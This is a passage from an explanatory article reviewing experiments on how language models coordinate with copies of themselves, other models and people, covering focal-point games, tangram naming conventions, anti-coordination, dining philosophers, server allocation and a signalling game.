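Both sides did better when a person was paired with the model than with another person, and the model's results were closest to those of the cooperative program. The greedy program gained because its human partners conceded many discs, but those partners ended with a loss.

Model size mostly affected the partner's earnings. With the plain prompt, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B both earned about 28.5 as Blue, but the human partner earned 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. More reasoning again made little difference. The models' success here is consistent with their difficulties in Nottingham, because the positions on the board suggest a division that both players can see and use without knowing what people like.

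Aharon and colleagues also tried a practical task based on 65 real incidents of missing hikers. They gave a model a terrain map centred on where a search would begin and asked it to predict where the hiker would be found. They tested four prompts that drew attention to human movement and salient places such as trail junctions and shorelines. The best prompt reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 incidents where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had been found near a salient feature, that prompt reduced the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But GPT-5.5 made that judgement with the true location marked on the map, and a rescue team wouldn't know in advance which kind of case it had. A lost hiker may also not be trying to reach a place where others will look, so the task is closer to "guess" than to "coordinate".

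### Naming tangrams over fifty rounds

A person and a model who start with different ideas of what is obvious might still agree after some practice. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested this with tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. Psychologists have used them for decades because the figures have no ready names. One player may see a skater where another sees a dancer, but pairs of people usually settle on a short name for each figure as they play.

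In each round, one player (the director) described a figure, and the other (the matcher) tried to find it in a grid of ten. Both then learned which figure the director had meant and which the matcher had chosen. They swapped roles every round and played 50 rounds, in five blocks that each covered all ten figures once. The first experiment kept data from 109 undergraduates. Some played with another student and others with OpenAI's GPT-5, and the instructions referred to the other player only as their "partner". GPT-5 also played with copies of itself.

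Jones and colleagues measured accuracy, the length of descriptions and how far a pair reused its words. They calculated reuse as the number of words that two successive descriptions of a figure share, divided by the number of distinct words across both descriptions. If "leaping dancer with raised arm" becomes "leaping dancer", the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4.

| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
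|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy, last block | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | 58 | in between |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Word overlap, last block | 0.43 | about 0.86 | 0.30 |

All three kinds of pair improved, but mixed pairs ended with lower accuracy than human pairs had at the start. The pairs of GPT-5 copies began almost as badly as the mixed pairs, then reached 86% accuracy in the second block. The copies seem to have built a convention from the history of the game, since they should have succeeded immediately if they had already shared an understanding of the figures.

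Shortening a description lowers the overlap measure. A pair that cuts 20 words to 6 cannot score above 0.3 for that step, even if all six words come from the longer description. The copies of GPT-5 hardly shortened their descriptions, so they scored higher than people partly because they repeated long descriptions almost unchanged. Shortening doesn't explain why human pairs had higher overlap than mixed pairs, since the human pairs shortened their descriptions more.

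People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Jones and colleagues used a smaller model to sort the descriptions and found that 68% of those exchanged between people relied on an analogy, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% of those exchanged between copies of GPT-5. Most of the other GPT-5 descriptions listed shapes and positions, either alone or with an analogy. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt.

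Directors usually stayed closer to their previous wording if it had led the matcher to the right figure. GPT-5 did this when its matcher was another copy of itself but, unexpectedly, showed no significant tendency to do so with human matchers, who most needed a stable name.

### A more humanlike prompt

Jones and colleagues then tried to remove the visible differences. They told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. In this second experiment, 39 people played with the original version, 39 with the new one, and 32 pairs of people played together.

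With the new prompt, the descriptions in mixed pairs were about as short as people's, and more than half now relied on analogies. The pairs' accuracy rose slightly, and GPT-5 began to keep its wording after a success with a human matcher. But mixed pairs still had significantly lower accuracy and word overlap than pairs of people, so neither long descriptions nor a preference for geometry can fully explain their difficulties. Copies of GPT-5 paired with each other under the same prompt used short descriptions and had high accuracy and overlap.

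Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need compatible ways of interpreting the figures before they can build a convention, and that two copies of a model have this because they share their training and prompt. The way the researchers developed the prompt may also have favored pairs of copies. They adjusted it in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions looked human, which tested whether GPT-5 could understand its own short names but not whether people could. A brief, analogical name can still suggest the wrong figure to a person.

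The evidence that the copies succeed is weaker than the evidence that mixed pairs fail. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, used pictures of baskets and kept one partner as director throughout. Neither mixed pairs nor pairs of models developed conventions, and the model pairs became less accurate over time. *TRACE* (2026) describes a tangram experiment by Zhao and Conwell in which pairs of people improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while pairs of five other models formed no comparable conventions. The tasks and models differ too much to say whether alternating roles, feedback or GPT-5 itself explains the copies' success.

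Researchers also disagree about what success in such games shows. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) argues that model pairs can succeed without the agreements that people form with a particular partner. For example, two copies of a model might repeat a description that would suit any copy, without adapting to each other. One could test whether they have formed a real convention by changing a copy's partner halfway through and seeing whether its accuracy drops.

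Training may do more than prompting. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model by rewarding it for being understood and for using few words. Jones and colleagues report that this produced conventions with human listeners, although the model was always the speaker. Vaduguru and colleagues first had to improve the model's vision with human descriptions of tangrams, because it could not give different figures distinct descriptions. Part of the gap between people and models may therefore come from how well the models process images.

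### Relying on a model to find the obvious choice

If two friends lose each other in a city and one asks a chatbot where to go, the Nottingham results suggest that the one asking should say who the other person is and where they both come from, and ask where that person would go. Without this information, the model may give an answer suited to coordinating with another copy of itself. Asking it to think harder is unlikely to help. If its suggestion depends on a fact the one asking would not have thought of, the other person probably won't think of it either.

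It also matters whether the other friend is asking a model. If both use the same one, they may well meet at a place that neither would have chosen alone. But they can still do worse than they would without a model, since two people matched more often than two models did on the prize question. A person paired with a model matched least often, and people usually can't tell whether someone else is following a model's advice.

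People don't necessarily notice a mismatch with a model after longer contact. After 50 rounds with the more humanlike GPT-5, 59% of participants believed their partner was human, although these pairs were less accurate than pairs of people. Participants also received feedback after every round, which people seldom get when they use a model in ordinary work.

Models tend to reuse their users' words, which can add to the impression that the two understand each other. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT. When a user had just used one of a set of common nouns, ChatGPT was on average 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use it in its reply. For users responding to ChatGPT, the increase was 14 points, close to the 10 to 13 points found between people. So if a user calls a figure "the skater", the model may soon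 do the same, but the user would have to ask it to point to the skater to find out whether it means the same figure.

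## Models from five labs told to match one another

An agent's partner may also be a model from another company. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this with five reasoning models from five labs. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. Each received the same 75 short prompts, such as "A capital in Europe" and "A surprising word". The instructions told each model that it was playing with other AI models and would earn a point for each one that gave exactly the same answer. They also forbade repeating the prompt, since the models could all have matched every time by doing so.

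| Model | Points (out of 300) | Matches per prompt (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 138 | 1.84 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 128 | 1.71 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 128 | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 127 | 1.69 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 123 | 1.64 |

Together the models earned 644 of 1,500 possible points, so on average a pair of models matched about 43% of the time. Five models form ten pairs, and an average of 4.3 pairs matched per prompt. If the models had split three to two on every prompt, 4 pairs would have matched each time. The ranking means little because the scores are close together and each model answered each prompt only once.

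### Pond, Springfield and a joke about two hunters

The models did well on concrete prompts such as a European capital, for which the shared answer was Paris. All five chose 7 as a number between 1 and 10. More surprisingly, all five answered "A minor lake" with "pond", which avoided naming a particular small lake when there are so many to choose from. Four of the five named Springfield as a minor town in the USA. Four also gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence without meaning, as an unusual phrase.

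The experimenter had expected all the models to agree on "a moon", "an island" and "an AI model", but they did not. For "an AI model", Grok answered "Grok", which would have worked well with copies of itself. Asked for an animal, Grok said llama, while the others said dog or cat. Four models called North Korea the worst country, while Claude answered "None".

DeepSeek and Grok both chose a joke about two hunters as the funniest joke, but they failed to match because each tried to write out the whole text, more than 400 characters, and their wording differed slightly. Asked for "a random looking string", Grok gave the 36-character identifier printed as an example in RFC 4122, the internet standard for such identifiers. That answer was well known in a sense, but much too long to be safe.

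The models were told that capitalization and punctuation mattered, but the scoring ignored both, so Gemini lost no points for habitually starting answers with a capital letter. Spelling could still matter, since a garbled character can make two identical choices count as different. For example, Grok's answer for the best wine appears in the results as "Roman©e-Conti", apparently because a program garbled the é in Romanée-Conti.

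No two models matched on "A rich man". Two answered with a poor man but worded it differently, one gave the title of a song from *Fiddler on the Roof*, one alluded to the biblical camel and needle, and one answered "nothing". One commenter thought the models had misunderstood the task and suggested adding a worked example to the instructions. The experimenter replied that the models' reasoning showed they understood it, and that they gave odd answers when they could find no obvious one.

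### Shared habit or reasoning about the others

Another commenter called the agreement "shared bias, not mutual reasoning". On this view, the models learned similar patterns from similar text and would have given similar answers anyway. The experimenter disagreed and quoted what Claude had written about "An island". Claude said it needed an answer other models would also pick and called this a Schelling point, a term the instructions did not use.

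Claude's reasoning shows that it understood the game, but Claude might have named the same island without trying to match the other models. Testing this would require giving the five models the same prompts without telling them to match one another. The post doesn't include this condition, though the experimenter agreed that it would make an interesting baseline.

Results from other prompts are a poor substitute. In Parikh's census, two models matched at least 40% of the time on average without being told to match, which is close to the 43% here. But the census asked for ordinary things such as trees and tools, while some of the 75 prompts here were deliberately awkward. Without the instruction, models might have matched far less often on those.

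A proper control would give the same models the same prompts and format rule, and allow as much reasoning as before, but leave out the partner and the points. It would also run each prompt many times. Adding a "guess" condition like the one Aharon and colleagues used would show what each model expects the others to say.

### An experiment with the missing condition

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, included most of these features. They gave 16 models and 301 people in the United States twelve open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a positive number. The three instructions were simply to give a valid answer, to match a partner's answer, and to differ from a partner's answer. People played with people and models with models, and each model answered every request 50 times under each instruction. The table shows how often two players gave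 the same answer.

| | Pick | Match | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Average over all pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

These results support both sides of the LessWrong dispute. Habit accounts for much of the agreement, since two models that are not trying to match still match more often than two people who are trying to. But telling pairs of models to match raises their rate of matching by 16 percentage points, and telling them to differ lowers it by 28, which would not happen if they acted only on habit.

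The effect of the instruction to match is probably larger than 16 points, because only the matching prompts also told models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that sentence to the picking prompt and reran it on the 14 models still available, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%, and agreement across all pairs from 35% to 26%. Thinking without a partner in mind therefore makes the models' answers more varied. Against this baseline, the instruction to match roughly doubles agreement between models, much as it does between people.

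The people also did worse than the models here, unlike on the Nottingham questions. Models often just took the first option listed in the Nottingham questions, which they couldn't do here because the requests were open-ended and listed no options.

### How the answers change

Match rates differ greatly between requests, which the total rates don't show. Each match rate in the next table is the sum of the squared shares of the five most common answers, pooled over all 16 models. The rates are slightly too low because they leave out less common answers.

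| Request | Top answer when picking | Top answer when matching | Match rate, picking | Match rate, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive number | 7 (37%) | 1 (79%) | 26% | 65% |
| letter | A (27%) | E (50%) | 12% | 46% |
| character trait | empathy (28%) | honesty (57%) | 14% | 38% |
| city | Tokyo (45%) | Paris (53%) | 36% | 37% |
| athlete | LeBron James (68%) | LeBron James (37%) | 49% | 29% |

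The models' choice of numbers is the clearest evidence that they weren't answering purely from habit. When they were just picking a number, only 6% of their answers were 1, so a model that correctly predicted its partner's first thought would have said 7 or 42. When told to match, most said 1, which stands out as the first positive number whether or not it comes to mind first. Ballestero and colleagues see this as a sign that models look for an option that would solve the problem for both players, as people do according to the theory of team reasoning. However, their experiment had no "guess" condition, so the models may have wrongly believed that others tend to pick 1.

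Agreement on 7 in the LessWrong test is much weaker evidence, because 7 is also the models' most common answer when they have no partner, at least when any positive number is allowed.

Trying to match a partner can also make models match less often. Models asked simply to pick an athlete mostly named LeBron James, but when they were trying to match, many switched to Lionel Messi (34%), Cristiano Ronaldo (14%) or Michael Jordan (13%). Each is a reasonable guess at the world's most famous athlete, but the models had agreed more before they switched. With cities, the models moved from Tokyo to Paris and New York, and matched barely more often than before.

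People trying to match sometimes relied on the current date, a cue the models lacked because their prompts did not mention it. The participants took part on 24 November, and the month they chose most often was November, with 36% of answers. Models most often said January.

### What the written reasoning adds

Ballestero and colleagues also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the reasoning that the 16 models wrote. When told to match, the models mostly reasoned about what would come to the partner's mind or stand out as a solution. Such reasoning was 68 percentage points more common than when they were told to "pick", but agreement between copies rose by only 14 points. Models thus often reason about a partner without matching it any more often, so Claude's remarks about the island are weak evidence on their own.

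The description of the partner made little difference to how often two copies of a model agreed. Telling a model that the other player was using an identical copy of it raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points. Describing the partner as "another person" raised it by 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The descriptions did show up in the models' reasoning. But these rates compare two copies given the same description, so they could stay the same even if both copies switched to an answer that people are more likely to give.

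Older models gained less from reasoning. In tests with a control condition, *Research update* by tbaylabs found that written reasoning hurt coordination in models below about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Models had to reach around 405 billion parameters before reasoning about matching made them do better than models with no instruction to match. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports that newer frontier agents can still fail to coordinate, even in very simple environments, and attributes this partly to poor reasoning about the partner.

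Two models can also fail to match because they follow different sensible rules, such as picking the middle option or the first one. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, a demonstration on a software company's website, five models tried to choose the same number from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 chose 3 because it is in the middle, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 1 because it comes first. Four of the ten pairs matched, about the same rate as in the LessWrong test. In the first round of Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models split similarly, four to two. They then saw each other's votes and settled on 3. Each poll was run only once, so these results are anecdotal.

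### Similar rates on different options

A much larger comparison seems to show that models from different labs hardly differ in how often they coordinate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including one focal-point game. Affonso measured coordination as the share of rounds in which the two players' choices matched. This share ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across the models, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. But cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

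A low coefficient of variation means that the models match their partners about equally often, but they may favour different options. Suppose one lab's models usually choose J, another lab's models choose F just as often, and both match their own copies in 75% of rounds. The coefficient of variation is then zero, but two models from different labs match in only 25% of rounds.

The figure also reflects more than focal points. Affonso combined six games, including matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't, so perfect play produces a match only half the time. The options in the two-choice games were arbitrary letters, without the kind of meaning that makes Paris or Springfield stand out. Players could also see the earlier rounds, so they could match by following them.

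Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed programs. In the coordination games, these programs included one that always chose the first option, one that always chose the second and one that alternated. A model can match such a program by noticing its pattern, without any shared sense of what stands out.

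## Copies of one model when they must match and when they must differ

Agents sometimes need to differ. Two agents working on the same software should edit different files, and nine agents with jobs to run should spread them across servers. These are anti-coordination games, in which players do best by choosing different options. A default that helps copies of a model match in other games makes it harder for them to differ here.

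Suppose two copies receive the same prompt, and each independently chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. They match with probability p² + (1 − p)² and differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

| p | Copies match | Copies differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Two copies can match every time, but they can never differ more than half the time, however capable the model is. With K options the ceiling on differing rises to 1 − 1/K. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, give the general version. If N copies must all choose different options, their chance of success is at most

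(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Five copies that each need a different one of five tasks succeed at most 4% of the time on a single try. Changing the shared prompt or the temperature cannot raise this limit, because it applies whenever all the copies choose with the same probabilities. But if something leads one of two copies to choose A with probability 0.95 and the other to choose B with probability 0.95, they differ 90.5% of the time.

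The ceiling on how often copies can differ explains only some failures. When Ballestero and colleagues told copies to name different cities, the copies still matched 27% of the time. With so many cities to choose from, the ceiling is close to 100%, so these matches must come from strong defaults.

### Thirteen models told that they face a copy

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model. Two were hosted frontier models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other 11 were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The copies saw a table of payoffs, could not communicate and played only once. Each copy gave a probability for every action, and the researchers used these to calculate the expected joint payoff. They also rotated the action labels to check whether a score depended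 on which action came first. The study included about 53,000 tests.

Its score compares the pair's joint payoff a with the joint payoff N in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, the best possible joint payoff O, and the worst possible joint payoff W.

s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N) / (N − W) if it is lower.

A score of 0 therefore means that the pair did as well as that equilibrium, +1 that it reached the best joint outcome and −1 that it reached the worst. For example, a game might pay each player 1 point if they choose different options and nothing otherwise. With two options, the equilibrium is to choose at random, which earns the pair an average of 1 point out of a possible 2. Copies with p = 0.95 earn an average of only 0.19 points as a pair and score −0.81.

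The models did best in games that reward matching or joint cooperation. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and two of the open models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored 0.7 to 0.9 in games such as stag hunt, where joint cooperation gives the highest payoff but cooperating is risky if the other player doesn't. In anti-coordination games, several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. In the two-option example, a score that low means each copy chose the same option more than 85% of the time.

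Some open models also did badly in battle of the sexes, in which both players want to match but each prefers a different option. Gemma 4 e4B, for example, scored −0.88. Two copies that follow the rule "choose my favourite" will always fail to match, because their favourites differ.

The hosted models probably succeeded at anti-coordination by using a small difference between their prompts that the open models missed. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods and battle of the sexes, and at least 0.86 in the other four types of game, which include anti-coordination. Copies with identical prompts would have chosen the same option too often to score this well in anti-coordination. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they also describe querying them as Players 1 and 2. A copy can break the tie if it is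 told whether it chooses the row or the column of a payoff table.

All the models received the information about their partner, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Sinishaw and colleagues also ran games between two teams of two or three agents, using only the open models because of cost. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B beat the Nash benchmark in most of these games, while the others often scored below it. With three actions, nearly every model scored below zero in nearly every game. Frontier models remain untested in teams, so it isn't known whether they would do better.

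### One branch name for 18 agents

Similar failures appear in more realistic work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of Claude agents that shared a project. In one early run, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". Almost any name would have worked, but two agents drawn at random from the 30 would both have chosen this one about 35% of the time.

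In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either ray tracers, which compute realistic images, or compilers that can compile themselves. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

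In another test, agents had jobs to submit to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs. This is weaker evidence of conformity than the branch names, because asking more often can help an agent whatever the others do, so a group of different agents might also have flooded the system with requests.

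Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. Its examples also lack a comparison group, so they can't show how much less duplication a mixed group would have produced.

### Five philosophers and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measured such failures with the dining philosophers problem, a standard puzzle in computer science. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, they are in a deadlock, where nobody can eat until somebody puts a fork down.

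Five copies of a model played the philosophers for up to 30 steps, either all acting at once or taking turns in a fixed order. Another group chose legal actions at random.

| Model | Deadlock, acting at once | Meals per step, acting at once | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 | 0% |
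| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0.30 | 0% |

Each deadlock rate comes from only 20 or 30 games, so GPT-5.2's rate is statistically indistinguishable from that of random players. The other four models deadlocked clearly more often than random players. But GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok ate more than the random players, so they understood the task well enough to make progress when they didn't get stuck.

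Taking turns solved the problem for three of the five models. It only helps if the agents respond to what they see, because five philosophers who each take the left fork in turn will still end up holding one fork each. Claude failed for a different reason, because it spent about 36% of its turns in the deadlocked games waiting until time ran out, which the researchers also count as deadlock.

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested newer models that took turns in a shuffled order. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% but never ate. Turn order alone therefore did not reliably prevent deadlock. The rules and scoring had changed since the earlier study, so these figures can't be used to judge whether the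 models have improved.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often in the original study, Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tried several changes with all five copies acting at once:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
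| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours and consider waiting | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| A rule based on each philosopher's number | 0% | 0.73 |

Gemini's deadlock rate also fell when there were more philosophers. With ten, a deadlock requires all of them to hold exactly one fork, and the rate was 10%.

### Roles need a rule

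The numbered rule required even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left fork first. The original prompt also distinguished the copies, by giving each philosopher a name, but it included no rule for acting on the names, and Gemini still deadlocked in 90% of games.

Yuan and colleagues tested this distinction. Two copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to collect eight targets in ten steps without communicating. In one version exactly one copy had to select each target, and in the other both had to select it at the same time. Calling one copy Leader and the other Follower didn't help them divide the targets. At temperature 0 they never finished, because after each collision both revised their choice in the same way and collided again. A higher temperature sometimes led them to choose different targets, but it also made them less successful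 when they had to choose the same one.

The researchers also compared ways of reasoning, all with the two labels and a temperature of 0.7. Ordinary reasoning succeeded in 41% of games that required different targets and 97% of those that required the same one. Asking each copy to predict its partner's choice raised the first rate to 73% but lowered the second to 87%. The predictions were over 90% accurate when the copies had to match, but only about 30% accurate when they had to differ.

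In their own method, Yuan and colleagues told each copy to work out whether the task called for matching or dividing, plan how the whole team would divide the work, and take the part assigned to its label. This method succeeded in 99% and 100% of games. The copies' similarity helps here because it makes them likely to arrive at the same division.

More capable models sometimes invent such a rule themselves. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed copies of a model in a ring and asked each to choose whichever of two colours its neighbours weren't using. If all the copies have the same colour and all switch, they clash again, and this can go on forever. GPT-4.1 nano barely reduced the number of clashes, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 58% to 73% of the way to the minimum, averaged over the run. The o3 copies wrote themselves notes to wait a turn before switching. Waiting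 doesn't help if every copy does it at once, so o3 still needed chance differences between the copies. In a few preliminary runs, GPT-5.1 found a rule that doesn't depend on chance, in which the copy with the smallest number switches and the others stay.

A sensible-looking rule can still fail to make the players act differently. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* quotes Claude Opus 4.5 on a game in which two players must pull the same lever but each sees the levers numbered differently. Claude recognized that exactly one player should switch to the other's lever, and proposed that a player switch only if it sees a higher number on the other's lever than on its own. But the two numberings are unrelated, so both players may see a higher number, or neither may. Under this rule, exactly one player switches about half the time, no more often than if each had tossed a coin to decide.

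### Private numbers

Randomness can also come from outside the model. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and two servers to choose from. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. The agents learned that A had just recovered from a failure, but not what the others would choose. If all nine chose A, only six jobs would finish. If each independently chose A with probability 0.74, they would finish 7.4 on average, the most that agents with identical prompts can expect. If six or seven chose A and the rest chose B, they would finish eight.

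All five current models that Ezaki and colleagues tested fell short of 7.4, and four sent nearly every job to A. The researchers then added a number between 0 and 1 to the prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs finished.

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
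|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

This is the cleanest test of symmetry breaking among these experiments. The last two columns come from the same prompts, grouped differently, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose A almost equally often in both. In an earlier run, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was 0.7 or higher. Different numbers therefore spread its copies over both servers, while a shared number could send most of a group to B, which can handle only two jobs.

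Haiku did not use the number until it was given a rule for doing so. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a number below 0.22 to use B and all others to use A, Haiku followed the instruction exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. A rule that covered only the low numbers worsened Luna's results, because many agents with higher numbers, which were free to choose, also chose B.

Models don't always use a private number in repeated play either. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) supplied one in an 11-agent game that rewards choosing the less popular of two sides. Few choices followed the number, and copies of the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not regain the advantage they had lost by acting alike.

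### Messages and spontaneous roles

Communication doesn't always help identical agents choose different actions, because they may send identical messages. If five philosophers all announce that they will take the left fork, each learns that their plans conflict but not who should change. This may be why one round of messages didn't help Gemini while three did. Over several rounds, agents can turn a chance difference between two messages into an agreed plan. In the three-round games, 76% of the agents' stated intentions matched the action that followed.

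Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for resources such as the job queue, but doesn't report testing one on the queue. The agents that built so many ray tracers and compilers could already communicate, so a forum probably also needs a way to record who has taken which task.

People sometimes divide up roles without exchanging messages. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied a game in which each player submits a number and the group tries to reach a hidden total. After each round, players learn only whether their sum was too high or too low and, in some games, by how much. If everyone corrects the whole error, the group overshoots. In games that gave the size of the error, some people kept the same number throughout and left the adjusting to others. These players made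 up 4% of players in groups of two or three and 19% in groups of ten or more.

None of the language models tested, all from older generations such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, ever kept the same number for a whole game. Maini and colleagues got another model to change its number less often by rewarding it for keeping the same one. But if every copy keeps its number, the group can't correct an error, so the copies still need a way to decide which of them should change.

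## A signalling game in which labs' models choose opposite conventions

Two agents sometimes have to agree on what a signal means before either has explained it. If one agent tags a file red, the other needs to know whether red means "finished" or "don't touch". Hayler, Chirra and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this problem in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Zero-shot coordination means working with an independently developed partner without practising together. Their main test is a short game called Cat and Dog.

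### The light and the wall

Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to work out which. Alice moves first. She can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall, or stop the game. The two players share a score. Using the light doesn't change it, removing the wall subtracts 5 points, and stopping adds 1. Bob then guesses the animal or stops for 0.5 points. A correct guess adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 10.

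If Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal and the pair finishes with 5 points. A light that both players read the same way earns the full 10, but nothing in the rules says whether "on" means cat or dog. Let p be the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice meant it. Signalling then earns, on average,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

This beats the safe 5 only when p is above 0.75. If Alice has no idea how Bob will read the light, p is 0.5 and signalling earns nothing on average, which is worse than stopping for 1 point. Bob's threshold is much lower. Once the light is his only information, guessing beats stopping if he is more than 52.5% sure of the animal. Avoiding a loss therefore depends mostly on Alice.

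A convention needs even wider support to benefit a population of models as a whole. Suppose 80% of models use "on" for cat and 20% use it for dog. A model in the majority earns an average of 6 points by signalling to a random partner, so it has a reason to signal. A model in the minority averages −6, which brings the average over all pairs down to 3.6. The population would score higher on average if every model removed the wall, unless the majority were larger than about 85%.

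*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for agents that learn by trial and error. The researchers trained ten agents separately through self-play, then paired the Alice from each run with the Bob from every other. About half the pairs scored 10 and the rest −10, because the agents in each run had settled on one of the two codes. The researchers' alternative, off-belief learning, trains each agent to treat its partner's past moves as random but expect sensible moves in future. A random Alice would turn on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light, but he does learn from seeing the animal. Agents trained this way removed the wall and scored 5 with every partner.

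### One light, two readings

Language models can play the game without training on it, because they can read the rules. Hayler and colleagues first tested text agents, which receive the rules, their role and the moves so far, and reply with a move. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them. Most pairs of different models still scored well below 5.

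In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini recognized that neither meaning of the light was better. It considered removing the wall, but wrote that a possible 10 was "much better" than a guaranteed 5. It then reasoned that "on" should mean cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 saw that the light was on and called "light on = dog" the "natural convention", since a light could serve as a warning. It guessed dog without considering whether to stop. According to Hayler and colleagues, Gemini also came to regard its own choice as natural.

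Gemini 3 Pro used the same code consistently, so it did well with copies of itself. Other models had no stable code. When the researchers prompted each model 100 times in the same situation, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whether they saw a cat or a dog, probably because each Alice sees only one animal and assumes that "on" stands for it. Bob can then learn nothing from the light, and if he guesses anyway, the pair will average 0. Copies of Grok averaged −0.75 points over 100 games and finished with 0 or less in 53% of them.

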